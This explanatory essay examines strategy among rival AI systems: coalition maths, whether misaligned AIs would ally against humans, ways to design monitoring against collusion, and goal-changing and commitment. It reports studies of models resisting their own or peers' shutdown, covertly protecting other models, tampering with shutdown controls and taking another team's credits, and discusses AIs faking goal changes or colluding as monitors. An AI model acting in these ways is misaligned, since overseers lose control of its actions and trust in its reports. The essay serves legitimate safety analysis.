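If one chess robot cheats another, the rest could refuse to trade with the cheater or attack it together. Whether they would depends on what each stands to gain by taking sides. Alliances can make a weak agent important and a strong one vulnerable, so an agent with rivals can't judge how useful more power would be from its own strength alone.

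### What strength is worth among three

Suppose robots A, B and C are competing for all the world's resources, and any robot or alliance with more than half of the total strength wins. If their strengths are 4, 3 and 2, no robot can win alone, but any two can beat the third, since even B and C have 5 between them against A's 4. Although A is twice as strong as C, B could win with either as an ally.

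The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, puts a number on this. Imagine that the robots join an alliance one at a time, in random order, and that the whole prize goes to the robot whose arrival gives the alliance a majority. A robot's Shapley share is the average of what it gets over all the possible orders. Three robots can arrive in six orders, which gives these results:

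| Strengths of A, B and C | Who can win | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | any two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 2 | any two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5, 3, 2 | A with either of the others | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 6, 3, 2 | A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, B and C together have exactly half the strength, so they can block A but can't beat it. A completes the majority in the four orders where it arrives second or third. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C completes it only in the order A, C, B.

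A gains nothing by growing from 3 to 4, but each of the next two steps gains it a third of the world. B and C can defeat A only while its strength is 4. If they see it building the computers that would take it to 5, they have a reason to attack at once, like the declining AI that starts a preventive war. A therefore has a reason to hide its growth, or to go from 4 to 6 in one step. Extra power attracts opposition until the others can no longer stop the AI that holds it, at which point the contest is over.

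Extra power can even leave A worse off. Suppose allies divide the prize in proportion to their strength, and A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. B would get 60% with C and 43% with A. C would get 40% with B and 33% with A. B and C therefore ally with each other, and A gets nothing. If A's strength were only 2.5, C would do better with A than with B, and A would get 56%.

A could try to break up the alliance by offering C half of the prize. B could then make a better offer to A or C, and so on. With these strengths, some pair of robots can always do better than any proposed division by leaving out the third, so no agreement is stable unless something holds the allies to it. When A's strength is 5, it needs only one ally, so B and C may undercut each other until A keeps nearly everything. B and C can avoid this by bargaining as a bloc, which would be as strong as A.

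### Balancing and siding with the strongest

Scholars of international relations say that weaker states are balancing when they combine against the strongest state, and bandwagoning when they join it. Suppose A, B and a robot, C, have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If C sides with A, it gets a third of the prize, provided A keeps its promise. If C opposes A, it gets 40% if B fights too and nothing if B gives in. If C trusts A completely, it should therefore oppose A only if B is more than 83% likely to fight. If C thinks A is only 50% likely to keep its promise, it should oppose A when B is more than 42% likely to fight.

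A strong AI with a reputation for rewarding its allies would find it easier to gain more. Siding with the strongest AI also becomes more attractive as it nears a majority, because resistance is then less likely to work. Weaker AIs are more likely to ally against it if they can talk and make commitments to each other before it gets that far.

Now suppose nobody can enforce the division of the prize after a victory. If A and C eliminate B, A can use its strength of 4 to take C's share. If B and C eliminate A, B can do the same to C, and if A and B eliminate C, A can do the same to B. Every possible alliance therefore has a weaker member that would be the next victim. If all three robots foresee this, the weaker member of each possible alliance will refuse to join, and all three survive even though none trusts the others.

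This protection fails if the two strongest robots are equally strong. If A and B each have a strength of 4 and C has 2, A and B can eliminate C, split what it owned evenly and remain equal in strength. The weakest agent may therefore be in more danger when the others are evenly matched.

There is little evidence on whether today's AI agents would reason this way. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes analysis of how such agents form coalitions as "conspicuously absent from the literature".

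### Are copies one agent or many?

The calculations above assume that we know how many parties there are. If a company runs a million copies of one model, the copies could count as one party or as a million. Suppose the robot with a strength of 5 divides itself into two copies, with strengths of 3 and 2. If the copies always act together, their joint Shapley share is still 2/3. If each bargains for itself, they get 1/3 and 1/6, or half in total, so the robot loses by dividing unless its copies keep acting together.

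Copies of an AI, like the chess robot's thousand copies, may or may not be loyal to each other, depending on whether each wants to win for itself or doesn't mind which of them wins. It makes sense to count them as one party only if they don't mind. Some cases fall in between, because copies with different tasks and information may come to disagree about how to pursue a shared goal, and further training could change the goal itself.

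Making copies of itself may be a convergent instrumental goal for an AI. Many copies are harder to destroy than one, and copies on distant planets can act without waiting for signals from the original. An AI that needs help can also copy itself instead of building a new kind of AI, whose goals it would have to get right. These arguments give an AI a reason to spread out, but only sometimes a reason to become several agents. One program spread over a thousand computers would be nearly as hard to destroy as a thousand separate agents, and dividing a mind can make it worse at its work because no single part may see enough of the evidence to notice a pattern.

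Rivals can give an AI another reason to copy itself, because some institutions give each member a vote. Goldstein's proposal to include AIs in democratic institutions would have to deal with an AI that could create a majority this way.

Copies can also become allies without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves, and some took risks for the good of the group, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that investigators estimated 95% of the agents that joined the group's attack on the AI company Hugging Face were running the same model. The rest ran a different OpenAI model, so agents did not have to be identical to join. But we can learn little from the incident about AIs from competing developers,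 which may have less in common.

### Humans as the smallest partner

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep some influence even if most superintelligent AIs did not share their values. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same. The Shapley value supports this in some cases:

| Strengths of the AIs | Strength of humans | Humans' share |
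|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 11 and 10 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 12 and 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 1 | 0 |

When two AIs are exactly equal, human support decides which of them wins, so humans count for as much as either AI. They lose all their influence if one AI grows by a fifth, although they are no weaker than before. They also lose it if a third equal AI appears, because any two AIs then have a majority without them. (The table treats humanity as a single agent, which is generous.)

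In the first row, the two equal AIs could also safely get rid of the weakest party. In the second row, the AI with a strength of 10 needs humans to hold the stronger AI to a draw, so it has a reason to protect them. Humans would be safest as partners of an AI that could not defend itself without them, but they would have to stay strong enough for their help to be sufficient.

### Would the AIs leave humans out?

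In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He predicts that the superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

AIs that could examine or simulate each other might cooperate only with those they predicted would cooperate in return. This would let them make the credible commitments that Fearon's gunslingers could not. (They might also merge their final goals as a form of treaty, which the next section discusses.) Humans could not check the AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky adds that if people understood AIs well enough to join such a deal, they could make one with a single AI instead of needing several.

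The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* takes a similar view. It responds to the hope that AIs whose goals conflict with ours would also conflict with each other, so people could play them off against one another.

Two AIs with very different goals can gain a great deal from working together, even if each wants the whole universe, because their conflict is not a constant-sum game. Suppose people are about to shut down two AIs, each of which values control of the world at 1 and everything else at 0. If people succeed, both AIs get 0. If the AIs overpower people and toss a coin for control of the world, each gets 0.5 in expectation.

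But an AI could also gain by siding with people. Suppose AI A thinks there is only a 40% chance that AI B would accept losing the coin toss, and that A would get nothing if B refused. The deal with B then gives A a 20% chance of getting all the world's resources. A would do better to help people against B in return for a quarter of those resources, if it values resources in proportion to their amount and trusts people to keep their promise. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends on AIs being able to trust each other more than they can trust people. That seems plausible for superintelligences that can inspect each other thoroughly, but less so for weaker AIs, which may be unable to tell whether a rival actually runs the code it shows them.

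A comment in the discussion *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* objects that the essay ignores AIs that partly share human values. These AIs would probably form a coalition around humanity, since they would have a concern for people in common. The misaligned AIs might then form a coalition against them. Such an alliance of convenience could be short-lived, like the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which broke down after 1945 but lasted long enough to win the war. Humans would be inside one of the coalitions, though not necessarily the stronger one.

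### Drexler's reply

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can design groups of AIs so that collusion is difficult. He made the case in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists conditions that help or hinder collusion, which in plain terms are as follows:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| only a few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
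| it works even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the AIs have similar histories and goals | the AIs are different, or have opposing goals |
| any two AIs can communicate freely | information flows only through narrow channels |
| they deal repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they know little about their situation |

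Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are practical and often useful anyway. Several AIs would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out its steps, and other AIs would monitor the work. None of the AIs would have to be trustworthy, as long as each had a good chance of exposing the others.

Suppose a plot fails if any AI reports it, and each AI has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, a plot among twenty AIs succeeds 36% of the time, and a plot among a hundred succeeds 0.6% of the time. If the hundred are copies that all make the same decision, it succeeds 95% of the time. Variety among the AIs therefore does more to prevent plots than their number does. If a plot needs only a few members, adding AIs can make one more likely, because there are more candidates to recruit.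 Dictators sometimes keep their inner circles small for this reason.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of AIs colluding under a different arrangement does not refute him. But his argument is about systems that answer questions and whose information people control. AIs that trade with each other in an open economy would have memories, choose their partners and deal with them repeatedly. These conditions, from the left side of the table, are also the ones under which reputation and the threat of retaliation can stop agents from cheating each other. Arrangements that help AIs live in peace may therefore also help them combine against humans.

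Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks how they could then use those AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and test defences, and to help people build the best ones before dangerous AIs arrive. This plan wouldn't require preventing collusion forever, but the defences would have to hold against much stronger AIs.

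### Do current models protect each other?

Drexler's plan relies on AIs being willing to report on other AIs, and tests give some reason to doubt that they would be. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. They did this more for models that had cooperated with them before, but also for some that had not.

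Most of the models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown 31% of the time with another model present and 1% of the time alone, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Most of the models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to help with a shutdown it considered unethical.

A later study, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed the general pattern in five models, although some of the rates were quite different. It also compared an AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and the four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI. They seem reluctant to harm a colleague of either kind, which is some evidence against the idea that AIs naturally see each other as allies and humans as outsiders.

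The cause is still unknown. Potter and colleagues mention role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine wish to preserve other models as possible causes. If the cause is sympathy, the models are not calculating what they would gain from an alliance, and a more strategic AI might behave differently. But an overseer that goes easy on other AIs is unreliable whatever its reasons. In the example of the plot, if this leniency cut each AI's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, a plot among a hundred independent AIs would succeed 37% of the time instead of 0.6%.

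### Are many AIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the Lag-Attack-Defense model partly to find ways of making a multipolar world more likely, think that if each AI had a 10% chance of being aligned, humanity would be safer with many AIs than with one. They say that humanity might survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, so this one-in-ten argument depends on how large that critical mass has to be.

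With a single AI, the chance of a good outcome is 10%. For twenty equally strong AIs, the chances of having enough aligned ones are:

| Aligned AIs needed | If their values vary independently | If there is a 50% chance that all twenty turn out the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 49% |
| 2 | 61% | 35% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| 4 | 13% | 12% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 11 (a majority) | less than one in a million | 5% |

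Twenty AIs are safer than one if four or fewer aligned AIs can protect humanity, and more dangerous if it takes five or more. If the aligned AIs had to outvote or defeat the rest, a single AI would be much safer. The case for twenty AIs therefore depends on a small minority being able to protect humans, perhaps by trading its support for their safety. This is plausible because the other AIs would lose little by leaving Earth its sunlight. But if they already had a majority without this minority, they might not need its support.

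The third column shows what happens if alignment failures are shared. Developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a method that fails for one may fail for all. The eight models that protected other models came from six developers, none of which is known to have wanted this behaviour. This shows that competing companies can produce the same unintended behaviour, though not that the models' final goals are wrong. Shared failures reduce the advantage of having many AIs if one aligned AI is enough, but they improve humanity's chances if a majority is needed, because the AIs might all be aligned together.

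War among AIs is a further danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if such conflicts were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer, but they think having several is better on balance.

If the AIs' values vary independently and three aligned AIs are enough to protect humanity, twenty AIs are safer than one unless the chance that a war among them destroys humanity is above 69%. If four are needed, a 25% chance of such a war makes the single AI safer. Aligned AIs might have to fight to protect humans, so the AIs that improve humanity's chances in the table could also make war more likely.

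## Will an AI with rivals still protect its final goals?

An alliance is safer for its members if none of them will later want to betray the others. Promises can't guarantee this when nobody can enforce them, but AIs may be able to change what they want, which people mostly can't do. That would go against goal-content integrity, the instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals unchanged. Rivals can give an AI a reason to change its final goals instead of protecting them, though mainly when they can see what it wants and it has no easier way to win their trust.

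### Why a lone agent keeps its goals

Suppose a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, considers switching its goal to thumbtacks. It has to judge the change by its present goal, and it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted thumbtacks, so it decides against the change. This argument covers only final goals. The AI will still drop a plan for one factory if it finds a better site.

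Bostrom considers preserving goals even more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, since a copy with the same goals can pursue them in the original's place.

Two of Bostrom's exceptions depend on other agents. An AI may change its goals to signal that its partners can trust it, or to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are.

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more hostile version of signalling, in which an AI adds a desire for revenge to its utility function. Suppose robot B could gain 2 units of resources by raiding robot A. Retaliating would use up 1 unit of A's resources and do 4 units of damage to B. Once the raid is over, A gains nothing by retaliating, so B expects no response and attacks. If A values revenge at more than 1 unit, and B can see this, B expects to lose 2 units overall and stays away. A then never has to retaliate, so its ability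 to play chess doesn't suffer.

An AI may also accept new goals because it has lost. Omohundro expects that a defeated system would rather accept a change that preserves some of its goals than be destroyed. A very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products in return for payment, and a criminal one might accept a desire to obey the law to avoid prison. If a roboticist has defeated the chess robot and would otherwise scrap it, the robot does better to accept playing one game of chess for every nine of checkers, because it would still play some chess.

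Omohundro calls the situations in which a system would want to change its utility function rare and artificial, while Miller and colleagues think there are a vast number of them. They differ partly because Miller and colleagues have in mind an AI that must deal with others of similar strength, so trust and threats matter to it every day.

### Giving up half a goal to make more paperclips

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its goals:

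- It expects the change to leave it better off, as judged by its old goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

The first condition can hold because others may respond to the AI's goal itself, not only to its behaviour. If they responded only to behaviour, an AI that could produce more paperclips by acting as if it wanted something else could apparently just act that way and keep its goal. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the AI values unless it changes its utility function. A change in behaviour alone would not satisfy the villain.

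They also describe an alliance between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. For example, each AI might have factories that can make 100 of its own product a day. If the two don't trust each other, each spends 40% of its capacity on guarding its factories and makes only 60. If the thumbtack maximiser stops guarding its factories, the paperclip maximiser could seize them and convert them to make 50 more paperclips a day.

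| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand guard | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Neither guards nor attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The paperclip maximiser attacks an unguarded partner | 150 | 0 | 75 |

An AI that wants only paperclips would break a promise not to attack, because attacking would get it 150 paperclips and keeping the promise would get it 100. Nobody will believe such a promise, so the thumbtack maximiser stays on guard and the paperclip maximiser gets only 60.

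Now suppose each AI gives half its weight to the other's product, so that both judge outcomes by the last column. Neither has a reason to attack any more, because attacking would lower its score from 100 to 75, so both can stop guarding. The former paperclip maximiser now makes 100 paperclips a day instead of 60, so the change was a good decision by its old goal, even though paperclips are now only half of what it cares about.

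Such a decision can have unwelcome consequences later. In Miller and colleagues' story, the two allies meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If joining it would produce enough extra thumbtacks, agreeing serves their shared goal, even though no paperclips will be left. After two voluntary changes, the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding to its new goals a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original goal.

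### Why not just pretend?

The paperclip maximiser would do better still by pretending to change, if its partner believed it. It could then attack the unguarded partner and make 150 paperclips a day, compared with 100 if it really changed. If the partner didn't believe it and stayed on guard, the maximiser would make 60. Pretending is better if it has more than about a 44% chance of working.

A subtler trick is for the AI to hide a program that will later restore its goals, and then sincerely change them. It would then pass any test of what it wants now. Miller and colleagues predict that many AIs would therefore search themselves for such programs, because an AI with new goals doesn't want its old ones back. They also expect many AIs to make their goals easy to read. Both would be convergent instrumental goals that a lone AI has little reason to pursue.

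An AI could try to prove what it wants by showing others its code, or by submitting the code to a program that reveals only the utility function. Both methods assume that the code contains a utility function that others can find. An AI built from a neural network has no line of code that states its goal, so its rivals would have to infer the goal from its internal workings or its behaviour. Behaviour does reveal goals, as Miller and colleagues point out, but it is weak evidence while an AI still needs its partners.

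The ability to change goals also makes reputation a weaker reason to keep promises. An AI that has broken a promise could win back trust by visibly changing its goals, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise. And if everyone knows an AI could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

An AI with rivals still might not want to be completely honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. If the AI can't lie, it announces that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, its announcements mean nothing and the attacker always raids the fields. If the castle is worth 10 and a raid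 does 1 of damage, the AI that can't lie loses 5 on average and the AI that can lie loses 1.

### Would competition make all AIs want the same thing?

Miller and colleagues' boldest claim is about an environment so competitive that a slight disadvantage is fatal. They assume that many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive and do not coordinate to limit the competition.

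In their example, each AI meets a random partner every day. The two can reliably cooperate only if each has goals that show it intends to. Let p be the share of an AI's goals that it devotes to influencing others, for instance by valuing loyalty to its allies. If an AI with a p of 51% attracts better deals than one with 50%, each AI has a reason to raise its p slightly above the rest. Those that don't won't survive, so p approaches 100%. Miller and colleagues compare this with a famine in which only the 70% of people who injure themselves most get relief, and nearly everyone ends up dead or close to it. The surviving AIs might all have almost the same utility function, one suited to dealing with other AIs.

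They stress that this might not happen. For example, the AIs could agree on a maximum for p, though each would be tempted to exceed it secretly. If the AIs' goals did become more alike, they might cooperate more easily, which would reduce the competition that made their goals alike.

There may also be no single best set of goals. Suppose AIs compete in pairs for resources worth 4. Two passive AIs get 2 each, an aggressive one takes all 4 from a passive one, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 1 each. Being aggressive is better only when fewer than two thirds of the others are aggressive, so the population would settle at a mixture of about two thirds aggressive AIs and one third passive ones.

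Perhaps the most important limit is that the pressure applies only to goals that others can see. An AI with hidden goals can pursue survival and alliances as instrumental goals and keep wanting paperclips for their own sake. Intense competition therefore does not by itself give an AI a reason to abandon its final goals. (Competition can also change which systems survive without any of them choosing new goals, as a later section explains.)

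### Contracts and programs that read each other

An AI that can make binding commitments may not need to change its goals. Suppose the chess robots, in their original prisoner's dilemma, sign a contract under which any robot that attacks must pay the other 3. Attacking a peaceful partner now yields 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 each robot gets if both hold back. A robot that holds back against an attacker gets 3 in compensation, more than the 1 it would get by attacking too. Holding back is therefore better whatever the other robot does, and both robots still care only about chess.

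When Tewolde and colleagues offered such contracts to language models, the models gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for most of their decisions, so they did not need kinder goals to cooperate. But two powerful AIs might have nobody to enforce the payments.

The chess robots could instead hand their decisions to programs that read each other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest such program back to 1984. That program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both robots use it, each gets 3. A robot that switched to any other program would face an attack and get at most 1.

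This program's weakness is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the first program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to avoid this problem. DupocBot, a later program of this type, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

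DupocBot will cooperate with a copy of itself, provided both programs may search through long enough proofs. The reasoning looks circular, because each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that such a proof exists. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs will cooperate, and anyone can establish from their code that they will if there is a short enough proof of it.

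Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer. They also studied programs that know only part of what their opponents will do, and found more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the programs knew more. They warn that such cooperation could be collusion among AIs that are supposed to monitor each other. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

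Reading code has proved much harder in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Glass replaced code with written descriptions of strategies, interpreted by a language model. A player read the other player's strategy, then either shared a sum with that player or took it all. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best, and the one that always took came last. This result partly depends on which strategies were included, since seven of the nine were conditional and only one shared with the player that always took.

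Language models can also read code themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but these programs were not meant to fool a reader. When told to use deception, agents did write misleading programs, but they gained little from them.

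An AI would find it easier to prove what a short program does than to prove what its own goals are. But the program must control the AI's actions, because an AI that can overrule its program at the last moment has the same reason to attack as before.

### Merging two goals into one

Two AIs could also build a third to serve both their goals and hand everything over to it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this with two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but managers and staff may not serve the merged company's interests. Dai suggests that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, presumably because they could design the new AI to want exactly what they agreed.

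Two rival AIs could build a new AI together at a site they both monitor and transfer their resources to it in small steps, so that neither ever gains much by backing out. Their original goals would then survive as parts of the new AI's goal.

They would have to combine the goals carefully. Suppose they agree on a weight of 60% for paperclips and 40% for thumbtacks, and one unit of resources makes one of either. If the new AI scores 0.6 for every paperclip and 0.4 for every thumbtack, its best plan is to make only paperclips. The thumbtack maximiser would never accept this. If the score is instead

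0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(thumbtacks),

each additional item of one kind is worth less than the one before, and the best plan spends 60% of the resources on paperclips and 40% on thumbtacks.

Merging could make a multipolar world less stable. In the earlier example, three robots had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and fear of betrayal kept any two from allying against the third. If the two weaker robots merge, they no longer have to fear betraying each other. The merged robot has a strength of 5 and can defeat the robot with a strength of 4. The stronger robot therefore has a reason to join the merger or to attack before it is complete.

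If every powerful AI eventually merges with the others or loses to them, a singleton remains. According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, AIs will probably be able to coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging in this way. The merged AI would have no rivals to accommodate, so it would have a lone agent's usual reasons to protect its goals. People might have little influence on those goals, because an AI would be a risky partner in a merger if its developers could change its goals and so undo the deal.

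### The race to commit first

The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly changes its goals so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, the other's best option is to accept $20. If both make this change, they both get nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions have a reason to commit as early as possible. Such an agent will give in to a commitment it learns about, so whoever commits first gets the better deal. In one example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different standards for a fair demand. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in an all-out war that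 neither wanted.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and think for longer before committing. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from more thought, but each could gain by committing before it learned what the others had done. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments while it is still quite ignorant. People rarely fight ruinous battles over threats, but *The Commitment Races problem* points out that an AI could bind itself permanently by altering its code, and that others might find its threats easier to believe. Kokotajlo doesn't regard disaster as the default outcome and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

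Another reply is that an agent can make greedy demands unprofitable by sometimes refusing them. Suppose an AI considers $50 fair and its rival demands $80. If the AI accepts with 62% probability, the rival can expect only $49.60, less than it would get by asking for $50. Committing to the demand early doesn't help the rival, since the AI responds the same way no matter when the rival made it.

This policy is a good defence against a rival that knows about it in advance. But a rival that committed to demanding $80 before learning of the policy will still do so, and both will get nothing 38% of the time. Two agents can also sincerely disagree about what is fair. If one believes that it deserves $60, an AI following the same rule has to refuse about one time in six. That is much better than certain war, but the losses could be enormous if the dispute is over a planet instead of $100.

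Some researchers therefore look for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. One is a surrogate goal, which an AI adopts so that others will threaten something it did not originally care about. Suppose the chess robot adopts the goal of protecting a worthless glass ball, and would give up as much to save the ball as to save its computers. A blackmailer can then threaten to smash the ball instead of the computers. If the robot refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the robot can still play chess. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016.

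Adopting a surrogate goal belongs to a wider class called safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such changes when others can verify a commitment only afterwards, and shows that deciding whether one exists can be computationally hard. A surrogate goal has to be in place before the threat is made, and an AI that has bound itself never to change its goals can't adopt one.

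## What do current AI models do when they compete?

Language models run simulated shops, lead imaginary nuclear powers and fight over energy in grid worlds. In many of these contests they threaten, cheat or fix prices. It is hard to tell how much of this behavior comes from having rivals, because a contest usually also changes the agent's instructions and available actions. A test without rivals gives a baseline for comparison.

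### A baseline without rivals

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks in a computer terminal. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that would usually help but would break a written policy. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to find it. In one task, the agent has to keep its team's cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it has to finish some analyses before a machine shuts down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls.

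The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the conditions, each of which covers 210 trials:

| Condition | Trials in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 1.9% |
| Policy is vague about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 8.1% |
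| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, but the official procedure can't succeed | 17.6% |

Agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that was useless, which is good evidence that they took the other shortcuts because those helped. They also tended to try the official procedure first, as they did in 74 of the 83 cases that a review confirmed. When the budget task had no legitimate solution, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

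The rate of shortcuts varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 trials when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

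Rivals could plausibly raise these rates by blocking honest routes to success. For example, a shop may be unable to reach its profit target honestly once a rival undercuts its prices. But the benchmark contains no rival agents, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list this among its limitations.

### Nuclear crises

An early study of military crises, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders signalled an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to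 all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated the lower-level action it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Threats rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

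The rules partly explain this. The side that escalates further on a turn generally gains territory, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces, but territory decides the winner, so a side gains little by conceding. In real crises, one side's gain rarely equals the other's loss.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning to the leaders that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Payne found that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This matches Powell's logic of preventive war, but the declining power had already been warned that backing down would bring on challenges around the world. The games therefore show that models can follow this logic, but are weaker evidence that they would arrive at it on their own.

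Deadlines seem to have made a large difference to GPT-5.2's results. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, mostly because its opponents exploited its restraint. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. In those games, whoever held more territory on the last turn won, so a losing side had nothing to gain from further patience. A known last round undermines cooperation in repeated games for the same reason. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

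The models' behavior depended on their opponent as well as the scenario. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

Every game had two sides. One always started with 57% of the nuclear power and the other with 61% of the conventional power. The games therefore can't show whether a third state would have calmed the other two, or whether a much stronger state would have been more aggressive. Payne leaves alliances and crises with several parties to future work.

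### Shops that make deals and break them

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, created Vending-Bench to see how well an AI can run a business. In the solo version, one agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location.

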